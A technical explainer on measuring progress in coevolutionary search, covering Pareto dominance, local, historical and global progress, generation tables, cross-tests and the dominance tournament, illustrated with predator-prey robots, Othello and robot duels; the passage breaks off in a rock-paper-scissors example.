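# Measuring progress with Pareto dominance when the tests or opponents keep changing

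## Systems, tests and three kinds of progress

Pareto dominance, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a rule for comparing two things on several measures at once. One ranks above the other only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Around 2000, researchers began applying the rule to coevolution, a branch of computer science in which programs and the tests they face change in response to each other. In that setting, a change in a program's score does not by itself show whether the program or the tests changed. Evaluators of AI models now have the same problem, because they revise their test suites from year to year and attackers adapt to a model's defences.

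### Quality that only tests reveal

A delivery company can grade a route by its length, but there is no such measure for a chess strategy. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* points out that one cannot tell whether a strategy is good without opponents to play it against. Comparing players, however, requires only the rules of the game, as de Jong and Pollack (2003) observe in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*. Many other problems resemble chess in this respect. De Jong and Pollack (2004) mention programs that learn a concept from examples, where the tests are further examples, and programs that approximate a mathematical function, where the tests are further points. They add that running every test is often infeasible and that approximate substitutes are likely to introduce human biases.

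Jaśkowski and Krawiec, in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, formalize such problems using a set of systems, a set of tests, and a function G, where G(s, t) = 1 if system s passes test t and 0 if it fails. Papers also call the systems solutions, candidates, learners or hosts, and the tests evaluators, teachers or parasites.

The outcome matrix is a table of the results, with one row per system and one column per test. *A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* (2019) describes the two sums people usually take from it: the number of tests a system passes, which is the common measure of its performance, and the number of systems that pass a test, which indicates how easy the test is.

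Take three successive releases of one program, M1, M2 and M3, and six tests, t1 to t6. The results are invented.

| System | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 | t6 | Score on version 1 (t1 to t4) | Score on version 2 (t2 to t6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| M2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 75% | 60% |
| M3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 100% |

A suite version is the exact tests, scoring rules and run settings used for a set of results. The test maintainers first publish version 1, which contains tests t1 to t4. Later they drop t1 and add t5 and t6, which gives version 2.

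M2 passes three of the four tests in version 1 and three of the five in version 2, so its score falls from 75% to 60% even though the program has not changed. The fall comes entirely from the revision, which removed a test that M2 passes (t1) and added one that it passes (t6) and one that it fails (t5). M3, also unchanged, rises from 75% to 100%. It still fails t1, which M1 and M2 both pass, but version 2 no longer contains that test, so anyone who reads only the new scores will think M3 has no known weakness.

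### Tests that adapt

In coevolution, the tests change because the systems do, not because maintainers revise them as in the example. *The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) gives the biologists' definition of coevolution as reciprocal evolutionary change. A change in one species alters which traits are advantageous for another, and the second species' response then alters which traits are advantageous for the first. Computer scientists use the word more loosely, for any search that scores candidates on their interactions with one another.

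The computer scientist Danny Hillis gave the founding example in 1990. He was looking for good sorting networks, which are fixed arrangements of comparisons that put a list of a given length in order. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) describes his two populations, one of networks and one of test data for them to sort. A network's fitness, the score that determines which candidates reproduce, depended on how many test cases it sorted, and a test case's fitness depended on how often it made a network fail. Easy cases therefore had few descendants, and the networks faced harder ones as they improved.

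Hillis reported that coevolution produced clearly better sorting networks than evolution against a fixed measure. The comparison is loose because, as Miconi notes, the coevolving runs also matched networks with tests by their position on a grid. Casas also complains that the article lacks proper measurements of performance. Sorting networks were a convenient problem because it was possible to write down a fixed fitness function for them, and Hillis used coevolution because it was more efficient. Most later work dealt with games or with predators and prey, which have no obvious outside measure. For such problems, the handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* lists even judging whether an algorithm is progressing as one of the field's peculiar difficulties.

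The method is still in use. *CoCoEvo* (2025) coevolves programs and the test cases that check them to improve automatic code generation. Of the four ways it compared of deciding which test cases to keep, the best was a Pareto method that favours tests that rate highly on both confidence and how well they separate programs. The choice matters because some test cases may contain errors, and under a poor rule the faulty ones can take over the population and give the programs inaccurate feedback. The method relies on an assumption that De Jong and Pollack make explicit: every real improvement in a system must show up as a better result on some possible test, and no test may show an improvement where there is none. A test case with the wrong expected answer violates the second condition.

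### The Red Queen effect

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that a long-established group of organisms is about as likely to go extinct as a recent one. He thought coevolution was a plausible reason. When a species adapts, the species around it may adapt too and cancel its gains, so it must keep changing just to survive, like the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay where she is.

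Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, whom Miconi quotes, argued that modern predators may be no better at catching modern prey than Eocene predators, some 40 million years ago, were at catching theirs. Yet modern predators might massacre Eocene prey. The catch rate, which is the score against current opponents, would then have stayed level while the predators improved.

The matrix can reproduce this. If the maintainers had kept only t3 to t6, M2 would score 50%, the same as M1 on version 1, even though M2 passes every test that M1 passes and two more. An unchanged score can also hide a loss. M2 and M3 both score 75% on version 1, but between the two releases the program gained t4 and lost t1.

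Computer scientists often use "Red Queen dynamics" to mean that a population keeps adapting to its current rivals and never gets better in general. Miconi thinks the phrase is slightly inappropriate. In Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, staying in place means staying alive, and the hypothesis leaves room for long-term improvement. Properly understood, the Red Queen effect is that a population's score against adapting opponents doesn't show whether the population has improved.

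In *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026) study agents that are copies of one language model with different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. The agents negotiate with each other over three indivisible issues, and the better negotiators tend to pass on parts of their behaviour to new prompts. An agent's fitness is its average result against rivals drawn from the current population. This relative fitness "cannot by itself certify progress", they write, because the agents face one another, so the average stays the same when they all improve. They therefore use relative fitness to select parents, but measure progress by each agent's average result against a reference panel that they froze at the start.

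Even against the frozen panel, the population's average can rise simply because selection discards the worse of the twelve original prompts, without any new prompt being better than the best of them. Chong and colleagues therefore count a run as training only if its final average beats the best original member. Jason Noble and Richard Watson were already using fixed opponents in 2001, when they evolved poker players by Pareto dominance. As Casas describes, they added hand-written strategies that never changed, so that they had something steady to measure against.

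### What "better" has to mean

A player can beat another without being the better player, as Miconi shows with a simple example. Suppose player A beats everyone except Z, and Z loses to everyone except A. If winning their match made Z the better player, a search would be right to abandon A for Z, which hardly anyone would accept.

He concludes that a claim of superiority needs two components: a common set of opponents that both players face, and a criterion for combining the results. The usual criterion is the average score. Pareto dominance is another. In the notation above, system a dominates system b on a set of tests T if

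- G(a, t) ≥ G(b, t) for every test t in T, and
- G(a, t) > G(b, t) for at least one test t in T.

M2 dominates M1 on the full set of six tests because it passes t1 and t2, as M1 does, and also passes t3 and t6. Two systems are incomparable when each does better than the other on some test. M2 and M3 are incomparable because M2 passes t1, which M3 fails, and M3 passes t4 and t5, which M2 fails. The systems that no other system dominates form the non-dominated set, or Pareto front, which here consists of M2 and M3.

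The average would have put M3 first, with five passes against four. Averaging lets two gains outweigh one loss, which is reasonable if the tests matter equally but less so if t1 checks for something dangerous. Under Pareto dominance, no number of gains can offset a loss. It therefore needs no weights for the tests, but it often gives no ranking.

Sevan Ficici, a researcher in coevolution, supplied the general term for this kind of choice, "solution concept". According to Miconi's summary of his work, a solution concept divides the candidates into those that count as solutions and those that do not. M3 is the only solution if the concept is "highest average over t1 to t6", but M2 and M3 are both solutions if it is "membership of the non-dominated set". Ficici complained that researchers had worked for years without saying which solution concept they wanted.

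The choice matters even more because wins don't always rank competitors in a single order. In rock, paper, scissors, each move beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one, forming an intransitive cycle. Cycles can also run between two populations, where they can be mistaken for an arms race. Suppose defence A1 stops attack B1. Attack B2 then gets past A1, defence A2 stops B2, and the original attack, B1, gets past A2. The defenders bring back A1, and the sequence starts over. Each step beats the current opponent, yet after four steps both sides are back where they began. According to *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), early attempts to evolve competing robots consistently ended in such loops, with the robots dropping and rediscovering the same strategies.

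### Local, historical and global progress

Progress means that newer systems are superior to older ones by some criterion, but superiority also depends on the set of opponents. Miconi argues that much of the confusion in the field came from people using the word "progress" with different sets of opponents in mind. He distinguishes three meanings.

A system makes local progress when it does better than its predecessors against current opponents. For example, a new chess program makes local progress if it does better than last year's release against this year's rivals. Natural selection produces only this kind of progress. A system makes historical progress when it does better than its predecessors against all past and current opponents, as when the new program also does better against all past rivals. It makes global progress when it does better than its predecessors against every possible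 opponent, including those that nobody has written yet.

The step from M2 to M3, with version 2 in force, comes out differently under each.

| Kind of progress | Tests that count | By average score | By dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | t2 to t6 | Yes, 100% against 60% | Yes |
| Historical | t1 to t6 | Yes, 83% against 67% | No, M3 fails t1 |
| Global | All possible tests | Unknown | No, M3 fails t1 |

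Whether "M3 is an improvement on M2" is true, false or undecided thus depends on two choices that a score alone doesn't show. The exact wording of a definition also matters. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* defines historical progress by the opponents of previous generations, while Miconi explicitly includes the current ones too. If only the tests of version 1 count as previous, M2 and M3 tie at 75%, so even the average shows no historical progress.

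People generally want global progress, but they can measure it directly only in some toy problems. A version of Nim with one pile of one stick and another of three has 144 strategies. Once Jaśkowski and Krawiec merge those that behave identically, six first-player strategies and nine second-player strategies remain. The entire outcome matrix then fits on a few lines, and a comparison on it is global. Nobody will ever write down the matrix for chess. In games like this, researchers instead test systems against opponents that the systems did not meet while evolving, taken from independent runs or from later generations of the same run, and often plot the results of one generation against another.

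Such measurements suggest that the distinction between historical and global progress matters in practice. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) followed simulated predators and prey over about 150,000 generations, with five repetitions of each experiment. Under its standard algorithm, the predators made historical progress until generation 130,000. Their performance against the opponents of generation 150,000, used as a proxy for global progress, stopped improving significantly at generation 80,000. For the prey, the two figures were 140,000 and 120,000. A plain version of the algorithm produced neither kind of progress. With only five repetitions, the experiments could have missed small late improvements. Still, for tens of thousands of generations the predators apparently got better against past opponents while improving little against future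 ones.

Whether historical progress carries over into global progress depends partly on the solution concept. Miconi reports Ficici's proof that it does not when the solution concept is the highest average score. Even if researchers have kept every result, a new champion can have a higher average than the old one against all opponents seen so far but a lower average against all possible opponents. Historical progress does carry over for Nash equilibrium and, under certain conditions, for Pareto dominance. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy, often a random mixture of several, against which no other strategy scores better than it does against itself. Both guarantees require keeping every test and result and running new and old systems against every opponent met so far, so a maintainer who retires t1 and stops running it loses them.

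## Replaying matches between generations

If researchers save copies of the competitors during a coevolutionary run, they can later test old systems against new opponents and new systems against old ones. The results provide much of the information missing from the original scores.

The results form a generation table, an outcome matrix with one row per generation of systems and one column per generation of tests. In most versions, a single champion, the best member by some rule, represents each generation. The diagonal holds the matches between contemporaries. Scores recorded during the run reflect only those matches, so all the other entries add new information.

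### Two tables worked by hand

Suppose defenders and attackers each produce four generations, and a table has a 1 wherever a defence stops an attack. Under steady progress, each new defence stops the current attack and all earlier ones, and each new attack gets past every earlier defence.

| Steady progress | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
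| Defence 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Defence 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Defence 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The loop from the previous section is an example of a cycle. Defence A1 stops only attack B1, and defence A2 stops only attack B2. The defenders alternate between A1 and A2, and the attackers alternate between B1 and B2.

| Cycle | Attack 1 (B1) | Attack 2 (B2) | Attack 3 (B1) | Attack 4 (B2) | Average |
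|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 (A1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Defence 2 (A2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Defence 3 (A1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Defence 4 (A2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Both diagonals contain only 1s, so anyone who followed the defenders' score during the run would have seen 100% throughout in either case.

Bader-Natal and Pollack point out in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* that entries in such a table are comparable only if the system or the test stays the same. The attack is the same all the way down a column, so any change there comes from the defences, while changes along a row come from the attacks. In the steady table, no column drops from 1 to 0, and every defence dominates all the earlier ones. In the cyclic table, the column for attack 1 reads 1, 0, 1, 0, and the four columns together contain six drops. Defences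 1 and 2 are incomparable, and defence 3 has the same results as defence 1.

The averages hide some of this. A defence that never changed at all would also score 50% in every row against those four attacks.

### Ancestral opponents and the master tournament

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller brought generation tables into coevolution in 1995. Their plots of "current individuals against ancestral opponents", or CIAO plots, require the champion of every generation from both populations. Each champion plays the opposing champions of its own generation and all earlier ones, and each result becomes one pixel in the plot. For the defenders above, the plot is the part of the table on and below the diagonal, which takes ten matches to fill. A solid triangle of wins means every champion still beats every opponent its ancestors faced, while stripes and patches mark abilities the population lost and perhaps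 regained. The plot can show only historical progress, because no champion plays an opponent from a later generation.

Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), added matches against later opponents. In their master tournament, every champion plays every opposing champion from past, present and future generations, which fills the whole square of results. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, observe that this square consists of two CIAO triangles, one per population, joined along the diagonal. With two populations, the tournament therefore takes no more matches than drawing both CIAO plots, N² for N generations.

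The upper half adds information when it is read a second way. The result of defence 3 against attack 4 shows how a new attack fares against an old defence, but also how that defence fares against an attack it never met. In the steady table all such entries are 0, so the table gives no evidence of global progress, however perfect the historical progress. If defence 3 had stopped attack 4 while defences 1 and 2 failed to, that would be some evidence of global progress, because the defenders would have become better at stopping an attack that did not yet exist.

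Real tables are much messier than these. Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks that compete for control of a cube. A full table for 500 generations would have taken 250,000 matches, so they used roughly every tenth champion and played 2,500. The smaller table misses short-lived changes, but it shows the long trends that matter for progress and is often easier to read.

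One of Miconi and Channon's tables includes an early champion that could beat every opponent the other population would ever produce. A successor replaced it by scoring better against the current opponent. The opponents then evolved a strategy that beat the successor and took the lead, although older champions could still have defeated them. Miconi and Channon attribute this loss to over-specialization. In another run, a new type of opponent beat every member of the population, and selection then favored the member that lost to it least badly. That member did poorly against a wide range of other opponents.

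Such losses are not always a sign of poor adaptation. According to *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, competitors sometimes do better with simple, easily modified strategies that suit the current rival than with complex ones that work against many rivals. Such a population might have many reversals in its table and still be hard to beat at any given moment.

A more practical obstacle is the number of games required. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011), which is about duelling robots, uses 288 games to compare two champions. At that rate, a full table for two populations over 100 generations would need 2.88 million games. The paper calls the master tournament impractical for this task and instead uses a dominance tournament, in which a new champion plays only the previous dominant ones.

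Conclusions also depend on whether researchers read a table by rows or by columns. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* dates the predators' historical progress to generation 130,000 because predators of that generation did significantly better against prey of generation 70,000 than against prey of their own generation. This comparison along a row shows that prey had become harder for those predators to catch, but does not by itself show that the predators had surpassed their own ancestors. The paper dates global progress earlier, to generation 80,000, using a column in which predators of different generations all face the prey of generation 150,000, so that date is better evidence about the predators.

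### Whole generations instead of champions

A champion may be a poor representative of its generation. Bader-Natal and Pollack object that the results depend on how researchers define "best", and that several definitions are equally plausible. Under Pareto dominance, for instance, every non-dominated member counts as best, and there may be many of them. Bader-Natal and Pollack add that researchers can learn little about the rest of the population from a table of champions, and cannot use it to detect several common failures.

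Their alternative, from 2004, keeps every member of every generation. An entry in the table is then the average result of all systems in one generation against all tests in another, with a failed test ranking below a tie and a tie below a pass. This greatly increases the cost. Take 100 generations, with 50 systems and 50 tests in each:

| What the analysis keeps | Formula | Matches |
|---|---|---|
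| Champions of all generations | g² + g·C + g·T | 20,000 |
| Everyone, all generations | g²·C·T | 25,000,000 |
| Everyone, a sliding window of the last 10 generations | (2bg − b²)·C·T | 4,750,000 |
| Everyone, every tenth generation | (g/j)²·C·T | 250,000 |

Here g is the number of generations, C and T are the numbers of systems and tests in each generation, b is the length of the window, and j is the sampling interval. Researchers can also combine the window with sampling.

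Bader-Natal and Pollack use this table for what they call population-differential analysis. They compare the newest and oldest generations of systems in memory on each stored generation of tests, then average the comparisons. A positive average means that the population has progressed over the generations in memory. Each comparison counts as +1 if the newer generation does better, 0 if they tie and −1 if it does worse. In the steady table above, defence 4 does better than defence 1 on three attacks and ties on one, which gives +0.75. In the cyclic table, it does better on two attacks and worse on two, which gives 0.

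The length of the memory can determine whether the measure shows progress. For example, a population might cycle through rock, paper and scissors, then return to rock, while serving as its own set of tests. With a memory of two generations, the newer strategy always does better than the older one on both stored tests. Paper, for instance, beats rock where rock only ties, and ties with paper where rock loses. The measure therefore stays at +1 forever, which looks like an arms race. With a full memory, it starts at +1, falls to −1/3 when scissors arrives and reaches 0 when rock returns. The memory must therefore be longer than any cycle researchers hope to detect, but they rarely know the cycle's length in advance.

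Bader-Natal and Pollack tried the method on a "numbers game", whose players are points on a grid, and on rock, paper, scissors. The numbers game is trivial, but it has an outside measure of quality, so they could check the analysis against it. They report that they could use the method to distinguish an arms race from cycling, forgetting and disengagement, in which the two sides stop giving each other useful information. Like the master tournament, though, the method uses opponents from a single run.

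### Opponents from other runs

Miconi and Channon say that testing a system only against the population it evolved with is like confusing a training set with a test set. They therefore had the champions from two runs play the opposing champions from both runs. Each run had two populations, and each population supplied 50 champions, so the highest possible score was 150.

The wider test changed the ranking. Several champions in one population had beaten every opponent in their own run, but only two of them scored close to 150, and others scored much lower. In the other run, one population also included champions with perfect records against opponents from their own run. After the early generations, all of that population's champions did much worse in the wider test than the champions of a population with no perfect records. Results from a single run could not have shown this, because a perfect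 record may only mean that the opponents in that run were weak.

Nolfi and Floreano had found a similar gap when they evolved robots against past champions as well as the current one. Miconi and Channon recount that these robots became much better at beating their ancestors' opponents, but in some circumstances lost to robots that had evolved without the old champions. According to Casas, this happens because success depends more on beating ancestors, and less on beating the current generation, as ancestors accumulate.

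Researchers can use the same idea to compare training methods. They run each method several times, collect the final champions, and match the champions of one method with opponents from another in a cross-test. A cross-test takes much less computation than a full generation table because it needs only the final champions, but the training runs may still take a lot.

### The 2025 predator and prey comparison

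Stefano Nolfi and Paolo Pagliuca used both master tournaments and cross-tests in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, published in January 2025. In their simulation, a predator robot chases a prey robot with slightly faster wheels around a walled arena three metres square. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the predator's score is the fraction of time left when it touches the prey. A catch at step 250 gives the predator 0.75 and the prey 0.25.

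They compared four algorithms, with ten replications each:

- Archive stores the best robot of every generation and draws ten opponents at random from the store.
- Maxsolve∗, a variant of an earlier algorithm called MaxSolve, limits the store to 25,000 robots. It discards a robot if another stored robot does at least as well on average against opponents from each of ten periods of the run.
- Archive∗ lets ten separate populations contribute to one store, so that the stored opponents are more varied.
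- Generalist has no store. It keeps 80 predators and 80 prey, and trains copies of ten robots against ten strong opponents for 20 generations. Then it tests the copies against all 80 opponents, and a copy replaces one of the worst robots only if it outperforms it there.

The Generalist method uses the other 70 opponents as a validation set. A change that helps against the ten training opponents but hurts against the rest will tend to disappear. Simione and Nolfi introduced the method in 2019, in the study of 150,000 generations discussed above. The plain algorithm in that study, which made no progress of either kind, evaluated every robot against all 80 opponents at every step, so it had none left on which to check a gain. This suggests that setting some opponents aside for validation may matter more than evaluating robots against many opponents.

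All four algorithms in the 2025 comparison had the same budget of 75 billion evaluation steps, which included the Generalist method's extra tests. The master tournaments divided each run into ten phases, and the results were averaged over the ten replications. With every algorithm, robots generally did better against past opponents than against future ones, and later robots generally did better than earlier robots against future opponents. Only the Generalist method improved in every phase. The other three sometimes got worse, but they improved more often.

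For the cross-tests, let A¹ be ten champions from method 1, and let O¹ and O² be ten opponents each from methods 1 and 2. F(A | O) is the score of A against O. The cross-test value is

c₁₂ = (1/100) Σᵢ Σⱼ [F(A¹ᵢ | O²ⱼ) − F(A¹ᵢ | O¹ⱼ)], with i and j running from 1 to 10.

The article prints the two terms in the opposite order and without the division, but this version agrees with the article's explanation of the results. A positive value is meant to show that method 1 is better.

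| Method 1 against method 2 | Predators as A | Prey as A |
|---|---|---|
| Maxsolve∗ against Archive | 0.05 (p = 0.270) | 0.04 (p = 0.933) |
| Archive∗ against Archive | 0.15 (p = 0.001) | 0.17 (p = 0.003) |
| Archive∗ against Maxsolve∗ | 0.04 (p = 0.112) | 0.12 (p = 0.044) |
| Generalist against Archive | 0.12 (p = 0.007) | 0.27 (p = 0.001) |
| Generalist against Maxsolve∗ | 0.13 (p = 0.001) | 0.23 (p = 0.001) |
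| Generalist against Archive∗ | 0.14 (p = 0.001) | 0.24 (p = 0.001) |

After correcting for multiple comparisons, Nolfi and Pagliuca count a difference as significant if p is below 0.0167. All the Generalist results are significant by this standard. Their conclusion that Archive∗ also outperforms Maxsolve∗ is not secure, because neither of the two p-values for that comparison is below the threshold.

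Another weakness of the formula is that it keeps the champions of method 1 fixed and changes their opponents. The value of 0.12 for Generalist predators against Archive therefore means that these predators scored 0.12 more against Archive prey than against Generalist prey. Strictly, this compares the prey, but the article treats it as a result about predators.

A second test avoids the problem by pitting all 40 champion predators, ten from each method, against all 40 champion prey, so every robot in a role faces the same opponents.

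| Mean score | Archive | Maxsolve∗ | Archive∗ | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators | 0.282 | 0.335 | 0.415 | 0.572 |
| Prey | 0.511 | 0.552 | 0.613 | 0.720 |

The Generalist champions did significantly better than those of every other method in both roles. But results varied greatly from match to match, with standard deviations of about 0.4 throughout. Two Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods. Another was effective against most prey but started spinning on the spot when one particular prey moved back and forth in front of it.

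These results are about averages. Nolfi and Pagliuca set out to maximize expected utility, the average score against all possible opponents, and not to find non-dominated robots. Even the Generalist method's check on all 80 opponents compares averages, so a robot may gain against 50 of them, lose ground against 30, and survive. Improvement in every phase therefore doesn't show that later robots dominate earlier ones. Maxsolve∗ uses a form of dominance, but only to decide which stored robots to discard, and it compares averages over whole periods instead of scores against single opponents.

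The tests also don't measure global progress directly. Opponents from later generations descend from those that the earlier robots faced, and they have adapted to those robots' descendants. Opponents from independent runs don't share this history, but they still use the same bodies, arena and kind of neural network, and here much the same training procedure. An effective strategy may be missing from every run if evolution seldom finds it. Both kinds of opponent are samples from the set of all possible opponents, and nobody knows how representative they are. A single opponent against which the new system does worse refutes a claim of global dominance, but doing at least as well against every opponent in a sample doesn't prove it.

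### Opponents of graded strength

Researchers can also draw opponents at random from the whole set of strategies. This estimates a player's average result against all possible opponents more directly, but random opponents are mostly weak, and a single average doesn't show how the player does against the strong ones. In *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013) therefore sorted random opponents by strength before using them.

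They worked with the board game Othello. Each strategy consists of 64 weights, one for each square, which it uses to choose between positions. They generated 500,000 random strategies, graded each by 1,000 pairs of games against other random strategies, and divided the range of scores into 100 bins. To obtain a player's performance profile, they had it play the opponents in each bin and plotted its average result against the opponents' strength.

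Grading the opponents took a billion games, while all 600 training runs in the study combined used 600 million. But the graded opponents can be reused, and because they stay fixed, profiles made at different times can be compared.

Against random opponents, players that had evolved by playing only random strategies scored 86.46% on average, while players from a single coevolving population that also met random strategies scored 83.63%. Yet when the champions of the study's five methods played each other, the coevolved players came first with 54.9%, and those trained only on random strategies came fourth with 47.7%. The order reversed because the coevolved players did better only against opponents with a strength above about 68%, where the two methods' profiles cross. Such opponents are so rare in a random sample that they barely affect the average.

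Profiles can be compared by something like Pareto dominance, with bins in place of tests. If one player's curve is above another's at every strength, that player is better in every bin, and if the curves cross, the players are incomparable. But each bin averages over many opponents, so the player with the higher curve may lose to some opponents that the other beats.

Profiles are least reliable where the opponents are strongest. None of the 500,000 random strategies reached 80%, and the top bins contained so few that Jaśkowski and colleagues left some points out. The champions in their tournament scored between 79% and 87%, so explaining the tournament's outcome depends on extending the curves beyond the data. A player that beats nearly every random opponent would have an almost flat profile near 100%, and the method could not distinguish it from other such players. Adding evolved players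 to the top bins would help, but Jaśkowski and colleagues warn that it would introduce an unknown bias.

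## The dominance tournament

Filling in a full generation table takes too much computation when every comparison requires hundreds of games. In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen proposed the dominance tournament, which records progress using fewer games. It keeps only a sequence of champions, each of which has beaten all the earlier ones.

### The rule

Dominant strategies are defined recursively. The first, d₁, is the champion of the first generation. A later champion becomes the next dominant strategy, dⱼ, only if it beats every earlier dominant strategy, from d₁ to dⱼ₋₁. Its matches against them stop if it loses one. A champion that beats d₄ but loses to d₃ therefore does not qualify.

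Stanley and Miikkulainen applied the rule to robot duels. Two simulated robots start on opposite sides of a room, lose energy as they move and gain it by eating food. When they collide, the robot with more energy wins. Two populations evolve against each other. Because both play the same game, their champions can duel, and the winner represents the generation.

A comparison between two robots consists of 288 games. Nine pieces of food stay where they were during training, and each half of the room gets one extra piece in any of 12 positions, which gives 12 × 12 = 144 layouts. Some layouts favour one side of the room, so the robots play each layout twice, once from each side. The robot that wins more games is superior, even if the score is 145 to 143.

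Over 500 generations, a full table for two populations takes 500² = 250,000 comparisons, or 72 million games. A dominance tournament that ends with 15 dominant strategies takes 500 comparisons to choose the generation champions and fewer than 7,500 to test them against the sequence. That is at most 2.3 million games, about 3% of the number for the full table. The actual number is lower, because the sequence is short at first and many champions lose before they have played every strategy in it.

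The saving depends on most champions failing to enter. If every champion entered, the last would play 499 predecessors, and the total would rise to 124,750 comparisons, as many as in a full table for a single population.

### The robot duel experiment

Stanley and Miikkulainen wanted to know whether neural networks evolve better strategies if they can grow. A robot whose network has a fixed structure may have to lose its ability to dodge left to learn to dodge right, but extra nodes and connections can add the new skill without removing the old one. In 13 runs of 500 generations, the networks started with no hidden nodes (the units between inputs and outputs), and mutations gradually added nodes and connections.

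These runs reached between 11 and 19 dominance levels, with a mean of about 15.2. New levels came quickly at first and more slowly later, and the last one appeared around generation 354 on average. In one run, a group of related robots began by following the opponent even when it had more energy. By generation 200 they had learned to rest when they had much less energy, while the opponent wasted its own moving around. By generation 267 the group's best network had gained a new node that let the robot switch to an all-out attack, and the robot could still rest when at a disadvantage.

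The game has no outside measure of quality, so the sequences from the growing runs served as the scale for comparing methods. The highest dominant strategy from one run played every strategy in another run's sequence. Its score was the position of the highest strategy it could beat, divided by the length of that sequence. For example, a strategy that could beat the 13th of 15 strategies but neither of the last two scored 86.7%.

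| Networks | Runs | Mean levels reached | Mean score against growing runs | Equivalent generation of a growing run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 13 | 15.2 | 91.4% | 343 |
| Fixed, 10 hidden nodes | 3 | 12.0 | 40.4% | 24 |
| Fixed, 5 hidden nodes | 7 | 13.0 | 80.3% | 159 |
| Fixed, structure of the best growing network | 5 | 14.0 | 82.4% | 193 |
| Shrinking | 5 | 23.2 | 57.3% | 56 |

The growing networks scored significantly higher than every alternative (p < 0.001). Networks that had the same structure as the best growing network, but evolved only their connection weights, still scored lower.

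The score depends only on the highest level beaten, so a strategy that beats level 13 but loses to level 5 still gets 86.7%. The ladders also come only from growing runs, so the experiment doesn't show how the growing networks would have done on a ladder of fixed or shrinking ones. Direct duels do support the result in the most lopsided case, since none of the runs with ten fixed hidden nodes produced a strategy that could beat the top strategy of any growing run.

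### What the number of levels measures

The shrinking networks reached the most levels and had the second-lowest score. They started with 339 connections, and mutations could only remove them. One run reached 30 levels, yet the shrinking networks' top strategies were on average only as good as those of a growing run at generation 56. Stanley and Miikkulainen explain that removing connections left a smaller space to search, and evolution then quickly found a series of tiny improvements. Each counted as a level, just as a large improvement would have.

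Even among the growing runs, the number of levels predicts the score poorly. One run with 11 levels scored 96.9%, while another with 17 levels scored 81.8%. Across the 13 runs, the correlation between levels and scores is close to zero, assuming the paper lists both in the same order.

Within a growing run, levels are more informative. A strategy one level above another won about 50 more of their 288 games on average. The margin was about 100 games for strategies five levels apart and 200 for those 15 levels apart. The rule guarantees that the later strategy wins, but not that its margin grows with distance, so this growth suggests that the strategies in these sequences can be roughly ranked in a single order of strength.

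Levels can also accumulate without any upward trend. Suppose 500 champions differ in strength, the stronger always beats the weaker, and they arrive in random order. The nth champion is the strongest so far with probability 1/n, so the expected number of levels is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500 ≈ 6.8,

with a standard deviation of about 2.3. The growing runs' mean of 15.2 is far above this, but their minimum of 11 is less than two standard deviations above it. New levels also become rarer with time in this example, so the slowdown in the robot duels doesn't by itself show that evolution was running out of improvements.

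The sequence stays at one level if the strongest of those champions arrives first, but reaches 500 levels if they arrive from weakest to strongest, even though the top strategy is the same in both cases.

### Head-to-head wins and Pareto dominance

In a dominance tournament, "dominance" means beating each predecessor head to head, whereas Pareto dominance compares two systems on tests they share. The two definitions can give opposite answers, as in Miconi's example of players A and Z, where P, Q and R stand for all the other players.

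| Player | Against A | Against Z | Against P | Against Q | Against R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Loses | Wins | Wins | Wins |
| Z | Wins | – | Loses | Loses | Loses |

If A is the first champion and Z the second, Z becomes the second dominant strategy because it beat A. But A Pareto dominates Z on the shared tests P, Q and R. If A and Z also count as tests, the two are incomparable.

No strategy can then follow Z into the sequence, because it would have to beat A, and only Z can do that. Z stays at the top even though it loses to almost every other strategy. If Z arrives before A, A can never enter.

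Stanley and Miikkulainen defend head-to-head comparison with an example of two strategies that have nearly equal records. Strategy A beats 499 of 500 opponents and strategy B beats 498, but B beats A. A master tournament that counts only wins would rank A first, which they consider a mistake. Their objection applies only to the win totals, since the full table of results would still show that B beat A. They also assume that a direct win should outweigh a slightly better record against everyone else.

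Miconi points out that a dominant strategy need not be better than its predecessors against past opponents, let alone all possible ones. The method relies on an unstated assumption that in practice a dominant strategy usually will be better. He finds this reasonable if the space of strategies is not too complex or chaotic, but adds that estimating whether a space meets this condition would be an interesting problem in itself.

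Stanley and Miikkulainen say they could have used a Pareto method to select robots during evolution, but decided against it because every robot in one population would have had to play every robot in the other. With 256 robots in each population, that would have meant 65,536 pairings per generation, whereas their own scheme gave each robot 12 opponents, for a total of 6,144 pairings.

### Rock, paper, scissors in two orders

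Rock, paper, scissors is an intransitive cycle that shows what the rule leaves out. Suppose the three moves arrive as champions, first in that order and then in reverse.

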